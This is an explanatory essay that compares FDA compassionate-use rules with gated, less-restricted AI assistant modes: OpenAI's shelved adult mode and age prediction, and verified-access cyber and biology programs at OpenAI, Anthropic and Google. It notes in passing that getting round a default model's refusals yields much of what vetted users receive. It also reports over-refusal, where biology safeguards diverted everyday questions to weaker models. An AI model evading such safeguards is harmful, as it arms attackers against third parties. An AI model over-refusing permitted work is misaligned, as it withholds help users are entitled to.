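# Medical expanded access programs as a model for opt-in, higher-risk AI assistant modes

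## What is expanded access, and what would its AI counterpart be?

Expanded access, also called compassionate use, is the legal supply of an unapproved drug to treat a patient outside a clinical trial. In the United States, a doctor who has run out of approved options for a seriously ill patient can ask the company developing an unapproved drug to supply it, and can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves drugs for sale, to permit the treatment. The patient must consent, an ethics board reviews the plan, and the doctor supervises the treatment and reports the results.

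AI companies face a similar choice. Some adults want an assistant that will do things the ordinary version refuses to do, and they say they accept the risk. Refusing all of them overrides the decisions of many competent people, but a company that agrees to every request will hurt some of these users and perhaps some bystanders. Medicine has had formal rules since 1987 for letting particular people take a risk that the general rule forbids, so it is a natural place to look for a design. How much of that design applies to AI depends on the purpose of each part.

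### Why regulators hold drugs back

Before a company can sell a new drug in the US, it has to show through clinical trials in people that the drug is safe and that it works. Researchers decide in advance who may take part in a trial, what dose they get, whether a comparison group gets something else, and how to judge the results. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes three phases before approval. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients with the disease and lasts up to two years, but it is still too small to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 tests whether it does, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years.

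Only about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases, based on FDA figures showing that about 70% get past phase 1, about 33% get past phase 2, and 25 to 30% get past phase 3. The numbers for cancer, which many of the most desperate patients have, look only somewhat better. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* counted 27 approved drugs from 261 US trials that began between 2007 and 2017, though most of the others were still in development or of unknown status, so the count may rise. Patients who join cancer trials at phase 2 have better odds. About one in six received a therapy that regulators later approved, according to Healio's medical news report *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025).

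Early results can mislead, which matters because a dying patient might reasonably decide that one in six is better than nothing, especially if those results look good. The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* describes cases in which a promising phase 2 trial did not hold up in phase 3. The drug, vaccine or device failed on effectiveness in 14 of them, on safety in one, and on both in seven. The FDA picked these cases because the results diverged, so they don't show how often this happens. It happened even when the phase 2 trial was fairly large, and even when regulators had already approved the product for another condition.

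Patients ordinarily get an unapproved drug by joining a clinical trial, but many cannot join one. The FDA's proposed rule of December 2006, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use*, gives several reasons. A patient may have a different stage of the disease from the one under study, may have already tried the comparison group's drug without success, or may live too far away. Sometimes enrolment has closed, and for some very rare diseases the company cannot find enough patients to run a trial.

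Other patients could join a trial but would rather not, because they may be put in the group that does not get the new drug and will probably need more laboratory tests. The FDA argued that if everyone could get the drug outside a trial, it might become difficult or impossible to enrol enough people to find out whether the drug works. This concern shapes the American rules nearly as much as concern for the patient's own safety.

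### Who may have the drug, and in what numbers

The FDA's *Expanded Access* page gives five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The patient's disease is serious or immediately life-threatening.
2. No comparable or satisfactory therapy is available.
3. The patient cannot enrol in a trial.
4. The possible benefit justifies the possible risks.
5. Supplying the drug will not get in the way of trials that could lead to its approval.

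The first condition covers more than life-threatening disease. Under FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009), the final rule that followed the 2006 proposal, "immediately life-threatening" means that death is reasonably likely within months, or that the patient will probably die prematurely without early treatment. A "serious" disease need only persist or recur and substantially affect daily functioning. In 2006 the FDA gave stroke, schizophrenia and chronic depression as examples, and it had already granted access for narcolepsy. It wanted to exclude minor pain, allergy symptoms and similar complaints. The second condition ordinarily means that no treatment exists, or that the patient has tried the existing treatments and found them intolerable or not effective enough.

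Unlike the other four conditions, the fifth protects later patients who need the trial to finish, so a patient can meet the other four and still be refused. FDA's current guidance, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026), rates the risk to trials highest for large programs and for rare diseases, where even a series of single-patient requests could use up the people a trial needs. The rules for expanded access therefore already protect people who never signed anything, as well as letting adults take their own risks, although the harm to those other people is a delayed drug rather than an injury.

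The FDA sorts programs into three sizes, and it wants more evidence as the number of patients grows:

- **A single-patient request** is an application for one named person. If that person's condition is immediately life-threatening, completed phase 1 safety testing plus some preliminary sign of an effect will ordinarily do. In some cases the FDA will consider animal data, or just an argument from how the drug acts in the body.
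- **An intermediate-size program** covers anything from two patients upwards, with no fixed ceiling. There has to be enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about the same size, and at least preliminary evidence that the drug works or plausibly could. The agency may ask a company to merge single requests into one of these; in 2006 it thought ten similar requests within about six months would be enough to raise the question.
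- **Widespread treatment use** can take in thousands of people. The drug must be in a controlled trial aimed at approval, or have finished its trials, and the company must be actively seeking approval. For a serious disease the evidence would ordinarily come from phase 3. For an immediately life-threatening one, phase 2 data may be enough.

Expanded access also has an emergency route for patients who need treatment within hours or before the next business day. Once the company has agreed, the doctor phones the FDA, an official can authorise treatment on the call, and treatment can start at once. The doctor must then notify the ethics board within five working days and send the FDA a written application within 15. Consent rules still apply, with narrow exceptions. Stanford's *Expanded Access Programs*, a guide for the university's own researchers, lists this as the only drug route that does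 not need the ethics board's approval beforehand, though every drug route needs the FDA's. The FDA has a practical reason for keeping the emergency route narrow, since by 2006 it had found that after emergency treatment it often never received the paperwork or news of how the patient had done.

### One request from start to finish

In an ordinary, non-emergency case, an oncologist might have a patient whose cancer no longer responds to any approved drug, and the only trial of a promising new one is too far away.

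The doctor first confirms that the patient qualifies and cannot join a trial. The doctor must also judge that the drug probably poses no greater risk to the patient than the disease does. The doctor alone makes this judgment. UAMS's *Expanded Access Information and Checklist for Non-Emergency (Compassionate) Use of Drug/Biologic* (2025), a form the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences gives its staff, lists six criteria and leaves the final decision on the other five to the FDA.

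Next the doctor writes to the company, which must agree before the request can go ahead. A company that agrees usually supplies a letter of authorisation, which lets the FDA consult the manufacturing and toxicology data the company has already filed in confidence, without the doctor needing to see them. The company can also file the request itself, as an addition to its existing application, and then there is no 30-day wait.

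Once the doctor has the letter, they fill in a short form, which the FDA estimates takes 45 minutes. It covers the patient's history and earlier treatments, the reason for requesting the drug, the dose, the duration and the monitoring plan. The application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA clears the treatment sooner or stops it with an order known as a clinical hold. The FDA may well know more about the drug than the doctor does, because it sees confidential results from the company's other patients. It generally cannot share those results, so a doctor may never learn the facts behind a refusal.

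The ethics board (in US law, an institutional review board) must also approve treatment before it begins. This normally requires a full meeting, but for a single patient the FDA lets the chair or one other designated member agree alone. According to the FDA's *Expanded Access* page for physicians, the board reviews the plan and the consent form to make sure the patient understands what kind of treatment this is.

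The patient then gives consent. The FDA's model consent form states in plain words that the agency has not approved the drug for the patient's disease, that the drug may do nothing or make them worse, that it may have unknown side effects, and that they may have to pay. Patients can stop treatment whenever they like, and the doctor can stop it without their permission, for instance if the drug is no longer safe for them or if the FDA orders it.

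A licensed doctor directs the treatment, which is generally limited to one course of a stated length. A doctor who filed the request also takes on the sponsor's duties and must quickly report to the FDA any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Treatment lasting a year or more requires annual reports. When treatment ends, the FDA receives a written summary of the results, including all adverse effects. The agency first proposed requiring only the unexpected ones, but broadened the requirement in the 2009 rule.

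Every party to an expanded access request can refuse. The patient can decline or quit, the doctor can refuse to apply or can halt the treatment, the ethics board can withhold its approval, and the FDA can impose a hold before or during treatment. (Right to Try, a separate US route created in 2018, doesn't require the FDA's permission.) Nobody can force any of them to agree, and this matters most with the company. The FDA "cannot compel a sponsor to provide expanded access to its drug", according to the 2026 guidance. Since 2016 the law has required companies to publish a policy on how they handle requests, but a company can comply fully and still turn down every patient.

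Some of the reasons companies refuse expanded access are practical. When the FDA invited comments on the 2006 proposal, drug companies complained of paperwork, expense and the risk of slowing their trials. Very sick patients also suffer many adverse events (harmful occurrences during use, whether or not the drug caused them), and a company may fear that these will count against the drug when it seeks approval. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had been unclear about how it used such data and that this may have influenced companies' decisions. But the fear seems out of proportion to the record. Adverse events from expanded access had led to only two clinical holds, according to Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access*, a trade-press account of the audit, and the FDA now states that it knows of no case in which such data stopped it from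 approving a drug.

### How the rules came about

Until 1987, patients got unapproved drugs through informal arrangements. By the FDA's account, more than 10,000 patients received early heart drugs this way. In 1987 the agency wrote widespread treatment use into its regulations, and by 2006 it estimated that over 100,000 patients had received drugs through that route. For single patients, the 1987 regulations contained an emergency procedure but no criteria. Critics objected that access went to people at academic hospitals, whose doctors knew the system, and to people with cancer or HIV. Congress responded in 1997 by putting expanded access into statute. The FDA then set criteria for all three sizes of program in a 2009 rule. In comments before the rule, some groups wanted nearly unrestricted access once phase 1 was over, while others wanted none until phase 3 had finished. Laws passed in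 2016 and 2017 required companies to publish their expanded access policies. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), dated 17 November, announced final guidance to replace the version from 2016 and 2017, and the FDA revised that guidance again in April 2026.

### Gated modes and two kinds of risk

An AI assistant's default mode is the one ordinary users get. A gated mode has fewer restrictions and is open only to users who choose it and pass a check. The gatekeeper is whoever decides whether an applicant gets in. AI companies already gate some modes. Whether expanded access is a good model for such a mode depends most on who gets hurt if things go wrong.

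In erotic or intense companion chat, the assistant plays a lover or a constant confidant. An adult who uses this mode might become dependent on it or neglect other relationships. A partner or child may also be affected, but the harm falls mainly on the person who chose the mode. The medical design handles this kind of self-regarding risk best. Much as a doctor and an ethics board would, the gatekeeper can ask whether the person is an adult, understands what they are agreeing to, and can stop.

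Security testing, by contrast, creates third-party risk, which falls on people who did not consent to it. Suppose a mode finds weak points in a computer network and writes code to break in through them. A firm needs this to test its own network, but a thief could use it to steal from a stranger's. Even if the thief understands and accepts every risk, that does not protect the stranger. A gatekeeper therefore has to find out who the applicant is and whose network they plan to attack, which a consent form cannot establish.

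In a single-patient request, the doctor weighs the risk from the drug against the risk from the disease, and both risks fall on the patient. With a security mode, the user gets the benefit but other people bear the worst of the risk, so nobody can weigh the two on the user's behalf. The closest medical rule is the fifth condition, which lets the FDA refuse a willing patient to protect others. But that condition guards against trials gradually losing volunteers, and the FDA did not design it for patients who might use the drug as a weapon.

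The medical roles match up with AI only in part. The right-hand column below is inferred from what each medical party does.

| Medical role | What the party does | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Consents, bears the risk, can stop | The adult user who chooses the mode |
| Treating doctor | Knows the case, makes the request, supervises, reports | **None.** An employer could vouch for a security tester, but would not supervise each use |
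| Company (sponsor) | Supplies the drug or refuses to | The developer that offers the mode |
| Ethics board | Reviews the plan and the consent form | **None that is independent.** A developer's own safety staff could do some of this |
| FDA | Permits or stops each use, with confidential data from other patients | **None** that rules on one user's request |

The first gap is probably the hardest to fill. A treating doctor has examined the patient, holds a licence, and stays responsible until treatment ends, whereas a user who opens a companion mode late at night has nobody in that role. The other two gaps leave the developer to do the missing work itself. In medicine, the company that owns the drug can refuse access, but it can't grant access without the agreement of the FDA and the ethics board. A developer that opens a gated mode supplies the product, writes the consent screen, decides who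 gets in, and holds most of the evidence about what happens to those users afterwards.

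## Which AI modes are already gated, and how?

By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had gated modes for computer security, and OpenAI and Anthropic also had them for biology. The people these modes could hurt are mostly strangers to the user. OpenAI also planned an erotic version of ChatGPT, whose risks would fall mainly on the user, but never opened it.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the mode on X in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out of sexual conversations and wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Financial Times. OpenAI first planned to launch it in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026.

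Critics asked how OpenAI would keep children away from the material. As Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI answered that it was building age-prediction software that estimates from behaviour whether a user is under 18. If the software could not confidently determine someone's age, that person would get the under-18 version, and adults would have ways to prove their age.

OpenAI had also picked a council of eight researchers and other experts to advise it on wellbeing, which it introduced only hours before Altman's post. It briefed them on the plan in January 2026, and they opposed it unanimously. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would get access to it. One member, pointing to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's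 own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead anyway. The council could only advise, whereas in expanded access an ethics board with the same objections could have stopped the treatment, because outside emergencies a doctor can't start without the board's approval.

Employees also worried that the mode might encourage compulsive use, drift towards increasingly extreme content, and replace real relationships. Engineers were having trouble allowing erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child abuse or nonconsensual sex.

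Then there were the age-prediction errors, for which news reports give two different measures. The Decoder, from the Journal's reporting, gives the share of minors whom the system took for adults, which was about 12%. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so the number of minors on the wrong side of the gate would have been

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million a week.

That is how many would have got past age prediction, and presumably far fewer would have gone looking for erotica. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the rate applied "at one point", so it may have improved since.

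The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports an error rate of about 10% across users, while Business Today (2026) gives the same newspaper's figure as over 10%. This rate can combine minors taken for adults with adults taken for minors, so it can't replace the 12% in the sum above. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users were minors. A system that labelled everybody an adult would miss every minor, and one that caught every minor but labelled 100 adults as children would have the same 10% error rate. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its system performs in line with industry standards, without specifying which kind of error it makes.

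How much this mattered depends on whether the mode would also have required proof of age. The Next Web describes a design that relied on prediction instead of hard identity checks. But The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that ChatGPT's app code contained a planned age verification step for the mode. If that step had required an identity document from every user, it would have stopped minors whom the software mistook for adults, unless they used a borrowed document.

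On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced another delay. It wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, and it said in a statement quoted by Futurism that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month it confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an agency report, says the company wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. Some investors had also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for so little extra revenue, which may have been the decisive objection, according to The Next Web. If so, commercial caution stopped the plan when the council could not, and it might not stop a mode that promised to make more money.

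### What the age check does now

The adult mode still had no launch date in early September 2026, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. But on 20 January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out the age-prediction software built alongside that mode, which now determines who gets the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version of ChatGPT on 18 August. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. An OpenAI executive said in an interview, quoted in Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), that it shouldn't call itself a friend either. These rules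 exclude most of what people want from a companion mode.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its age prediction software considers how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. It may also consider the general topics a person talks about. When the age is uncertain, the software defaults to the safer version. A lower threshold for classifying someone as a minor will catch more minors but also put more adults in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults complained about this after the rollout.

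An adult whom the software moves into the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. An outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country, according to OpenAI's November 2026 help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. Verification isn't open to every account, but an adult moved into the teen version this way can use it at any time.

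An adult misclassified as a minor therefore has a reason to complain and a way to fix the mistake. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult has no reason to report it, so complaints will reveal far fewer of these errors, even though the gate exists to prevent them. OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is not perfect, but the help page gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the 12% has come down.

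Correct placement also does little good if the teen version doesn't follow its own rules. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media published tests in which ChatGPT for Teens failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026), reporting the same result in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, writes that the guardrails were not working as promised.

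If OpenAI revives the adult mode, Persona's check could show that an applicant is an adult, but not whether they understand the risk of becoming dependent on a chatbot or are already dependent on one. Dependence was half of the council's objection.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

To test whether a weakness in its software is real, a firm may have to write code that exploits it. ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards include classifiers, programs that scan conversations for dangerous content. They can't identify from a request for such code who will use it, so they will block some legitimate work.

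Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's answer: it checks who the user is and then blocks less. In April 2026 the company was expanding the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By May, as set out in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), there were three levels:

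1. The default GPT-5.5 model, with standard safeguards, for general work and ordinary programming.
2. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, for verified defenders. It refuses less often when they review code, sort reported weaknesses by urgency, analyse malicious software or check that a repair works.
3. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model in limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. It is the most permissive of the three and will help with authorised attacks, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. OpenAI asks for stronger verification and tighter account controls in return.

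The safeguards still block credential theft, the spread of malware, attacks on other people's systems, and methods for staying hidden after a break-in.

OpenAI trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than the ordinary model and did not intend it to be much more capable. The gate therefore controls which requests the model refuses more than what it is able to do. Anyone who bypassed the ordinary model's refusals would get much of what an approved user gets, without showing an identity document.

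To qualify, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. An organisation may have to describe its security work and the tasks it wants help with. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen security for others. That last factor has no equivalent in a single-patient request, where the doctor weighs only what the drug might do for the patient. With these AI modes, other people carry the risk, so it seems fair that some of the benefit should go to others too.

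Approved users also have to protect their accounts, because anyone who steals a verified defender's login gets the defender's permissions. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on a stricter form of sign-in. Organisations could instead attest that their staff log in by a method that a fake login page cannot capture. OpenAI later required individuals to have a physical security key as well, and gave existing users until 1 October to get one. The stricter sign-in disables passwords and email recovery, so a user who loses every key may lose the account permanently.

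The nearest thing to a consent form is OpenAI's contract with participating organisations. It requires the customer to state that its application is true, to use the access only for authorised defensive work by its own staff, and to report any suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. The customer must also cover, without limit, OpenAI's costs if a third party wins money because someone broke the terms. A medical consent form describes what might happen to the patient, whereas this contract covers what customers may do to others and who pays if they break the terms. It protects OpenAI if it is sued, but gives nothing directly to the owner of a damaged network.

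The rules allow work only on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. OpenAI's public pages don't describe anyone checking who owns each target, so this restriction mostly depends on the user's word. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form that it does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse.

OpenAI has since renamed the program Daybreak. Its Blue tier roughly continues the second level of May 2026, and Red continues the third. Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, which is for businesses, though a few individuals have Red as an exception. After approval, an organisation's administrator must still enable access for particular people or projects, and reduced refusals must be switched on for each request.

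The terms have become stricter with newer models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two of the GPT-6 models. On the GPT-6.1 models and GPT-6 Astra, Blue users get the standard safeguards unless their organisation also holds Red. On the GPT-6.2 models, Blue makes no difference. An independent researcher who has passed every check therefore gets the same refusals on OpenAI's newest models as a member of the public. Red organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need further approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

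### Anthropic and Google's security programs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a single level of security access until October 2026, when it introduced three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page that was current in early December, sets them out:

| Tier | What it is for | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
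| Red Team | Authorised break-ins and building the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The FDA wants more evidence about a drug as the number of patients grows. Anthropic makes a similar trade-off but adjusts the number of users, allowing fewer as the permitted work gets more dangerous.

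The evidence that applicants must supply also increases. An individual who wants Defense access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team access for its own testers must prove that it runs a real security programme, name the team and its leader, and supply professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic relies on the company's promise rather than checking each test, but the promise at least covers the system owner's consent, which is the consent that matters in security testing.

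Specialized access is the only tier that involves an outside body. Anthropic reviews each application for it in depth "in collaboration with the US government". The government's role here is the closest equivalent to the FDA's in any of these programs, though Anthropic does not say whether the government can veto an application. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

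Some activity is off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. The rule on stated intent will stop careless criminals but probably not those who hide their intentions, so Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch them. It normally keeps users' data and has people review the conversations that its software flags, though some organisations are exempt from data retention.

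In the October version of its page, Anthropic also explained why it might turn an organisation away. It considers whether it can confirm what the organisation does, and whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or use it for something else. Much of Anthropic's decision therefore depends on where the capability might end up, which a doctor judging a single-patient request for a drug seldom has to consider.

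Google launched a narrower program, Fairwind, on 2 September 2026. It gives governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms early access to Google's security models, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Flynn (2026) reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that more than 650 partners were taking part at launch.

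According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their own security staff, may not share or resell it, and must track how employees use it. Google thus leaves much of the daily supervision to the employer. An employer can at least discipline a tester who misuses the model, and will often know which systems that tester is supposed to be working on.

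### Biology

Approval for security work does not carry over to biology. Anthropic says that its security program leaves the biology safeguards in place in every tier, and OpenAI has separate applications for the two fields.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. An applicant must show its identity, the authority of the person applying to act for it, and that the research fits its institutional mission. A charity that treats eye disease, for example, would have to explain why it wanted help with an unrelated virus. In the contract, applicants also attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the program. They must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

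That named person partly fills the role of the treating doctor, because they know the work, watch over it and have a duty to report problems. But unlike the doctor, they answer to the organisation that wants the access, and they don't need a licence that an outside body could take away.

OpenAI also has a family of biology models, GPT-Rosalind, with two tiers. Discovery supports everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research is for work at the frontier. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Research offers the stronger models. OpenAI gives no reason. Perhaps it trusts Research organisations more because they go through an additional review. If so, stricter screening at the start allows lighter supervision afterwards. Medical expanded access doesn't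 work this way, because the doctor has to report serious unexpected reactions however carefully the FDA and the ethics board examined the request.

Laboratories at US universities can apply for Rosalind through a separate plan. The lead scientist or another designated person applies and then controls who in the laboratory gets access.

Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers who want advanced biology capabilities. In September 2026 it was by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a vendor's guide. Researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The check may resemble one described in an earlier Anthropic safety report, in which staff manually vetted users before exempting them from its classifiers. They looked at whether the user's organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies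 and kept its information secure. Anthropic has also offered possible exemptions to individual projects in a grant scheme for rare-disease research, which is about as close as any of these companies comes to a single-patient request.

A company can also reduce the demand for a gated mode by improving the default one. When users of Claude Fable 5 asked about biology, its safeguards often switched them to a less capable model, even for everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Most of the people who benefited had probably never needed vetting. Similarly, once the FDA approves a drug, patients no longer have to request it one at a time.

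### The programs side by side

The developer decides who gets into each of these programs, with government involvement in one tier of one program. The companies publish some participation numbers on their public pages, but not how many applicants they refused, how many approved users they caught misusing the access, or whether anyone was harmed. "Not published" in the table means that the information is in neither the companies' pages nor the press reports.

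| Program | Eligibility test | Consent step | Gatekeeper | Monitoring | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adult mode (never launched) | Aged 18 or over | Not published | OpenAI | Not published | None, as it never opened |
| ChatGPT's ordinary adult version | Stated age and age prediction; Persona check for adults placed in the teen version | Not published | OpenAI, with Persona checking disputed ages | Repeated age prediction until the user verifies | Not published by OpenAI; press reports of 12% of minors taken for adults |
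| OpenAI Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber) | Identity, intended use and account security; businesses only for Red | Contract on permitted use, reporting and liability | OpenAI | OpenAI looks for misuse; customers must report it | Rough enrolment in April 2026; otherwise not published |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Verified organisation whose research fits its mission | Contract with attestations | OpenAI | A named person at the organisation; 24-hour notice of misuse | Not published |
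| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Verified organisation or US university laboratory | An owner or administrator accepts the terms (institutional route) | OpenAI | By OpenAI, stricter for Discovery than for Research | Not published |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Identity, security controls and, for higher tiers, proof of professional work | Applicant accepts the program terms | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized access | Retained data and human review of flagged use, with some exemptions | Not published |
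| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers; detailed criteria not published | Not published | Anthropic | Not published | Not published |
| Google Fairwind | Background check on the organisation | Organisation agrees to operating terms | Google | Partners track their employees' use | More than 650 partners; otherwise not published |

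## Does case-by-case review matter if almost every request is approved?

The FDA hardly ever refuses a single-patient request. It received 17,964 of them in fiscal years 2019 to 2023 and allowed 17,806, about 99%, according to FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. An approval rate that high makes the review look like a formality. Since 2018, the Right to Try law has let doctors deal directly with drug companies without asking the FDA, which provides some evidence on whether patients lose anything without the review.

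The approval rate varied by type of request. More than a third of all the requests were emergency requests for biological products (such as blood products and gene therapies) made in fiscal year 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic began. The FDA allowed all but seven of those 6,292, but leaving them out only lowers the approval rate to 98.7%. Reviewers refused 0.3% of emergency requests and 1.9% of the others. The refusal rate was highest for non-emergency requests for biological products, but reviewers still refused only 46 of 736.

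### What reviewers change

An approval rate doesn't distinguish between requests the FDA allows as submitted and those it allows after asking the doctor to change them. *Ten-Year Experience for the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, Part 2*, an internal FDA study by Jarow, Lemery and Bugin, looked at both kinds of decision.

Over ten years, the agency's drug centre received almost 9,000 applications and turned down 62. The usual reason for refusing an emergency request was that the patient was stable on their current treatment, so there was no emergency. The centre turned down other applications because they were incomplete, they proposed an unsafe dose, the drug had already failed against the disease, or the patient had an adequate alternative.

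The study also took a random sample of 150 non-emergency requests that the centre had allowed. In 11% of them, or about 16 requests, the FDA had recommended changes to the dose, the safety monitoring or the consent form. If that older rate held for all the requests allowed in 2019 to 2023, reviewers would have altered

0.11 × 17,806 ≈ 1,959 requests,

which is about 12 for each of the 158 they refused.

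That figure is probably too high, because the sample contained no emergencies, which officials often settle in one phone call, with less room for changes. For non-emergency requests alone, the 11% rate gives about 672 altered requests against 118 refusals, or roughly six to one. With a sample of only 150, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%, which would put the ratio between three and nine to one. Even at the low end, reviewers alter about three times as many requests as they refuse. The study did not measure whether patients did better as a result.

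The review doesn't take long. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2016 that the agency usually granted emergency requests immediately by phone and handled the rest in a median of four days. *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim*, from FactCheck.org, quotes his testimony and collects much of the later evidence. Four days can matter to someone who is dying, but getting a company to agree to provide the drug may take a doctor much longer.

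### What the FDA knows that the doctor doesn't

The FDA can improve a treatment plan because it holds the drug company's confidential data on other patients. Suppose two people at other hospitals developed liver damage on the dose that a doctor now proposes. The doctor has no way to know this, but the FDA can see it in the data and ask for a lower dose or weekly blood tests.

FDA rules generally keep such data between the agency and the company, so a change to the treatment plan may be the only way that earlier patients' experiences help protect the next one. For the same reason, a more careful doctor or a second opinion can't fully replace the review.

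The company has its own data and could warn the doctor, but it may not know everything the FDA knows. Johnson & Johnson requires FDA review when it supplies unapproved drugs, and its policy refers to safety data "of which the FDA may be uniquely aware". The policy gives no example, but a likely one is a side effect of a rival's similar drug that the rival has reported to the FDA in confidence.

Case-by-case review can be worth having even if it approves 99% of requests in ordinary years, because reviewers can also notice patterns across requests. In fiscal year 2018, the FDA received a large number of non-emergency requests for the same biological product. It decided that the risks were unreasonable for these patients or that it had too little information to judge. FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive* records only 52 approvals out of 123 requests in that category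 that year, or 42%. Without the requests for that product, the rate would have been 91%. Each doctor who applied may have seen one patient with few options and a product that seemed worth trying, and only the FDA could see how many doctors were requesting the same doubtful product.

### A treatment built for one infant

KJ was two days old when he became lethargic and struggled to breathe. The ammonia in his blood was about 30 times the normal limit. He had severe CPS1 deficiency, an inherited disease in which the liver lacks an enzyme needed to turn ammonia into urea. The ammonia builds up and can damage the brain or kill. The usual treatment is a liver transplant, but babies typically have to wait until they are at least a year old, and KJ could have suffered permanent brain damage in the meantime.

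His doctors, at the Children’s Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania, instead made a gene-editing drug to correct his particular mutation. Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas, in *A platform genome editing medicinal product for inborn errors of metabolism*, a presentation by the two doctors who led the work, give the timeline:

| Time | Step completed |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Choosing an editing tool by testing candidates in cells |
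| 4 months | Making a batch of the drug for safety tests |
| 5 months | Testing that batch in mice that carried KJ's mutation |
| 6 months | Checking for edits in the wrong parts of the genome |
| 6.5 months | Single-patient application to the FDA |
| Late February 2025, day 208 of KJ's life | First dose |
| March and April 2025 | Second and third doses |

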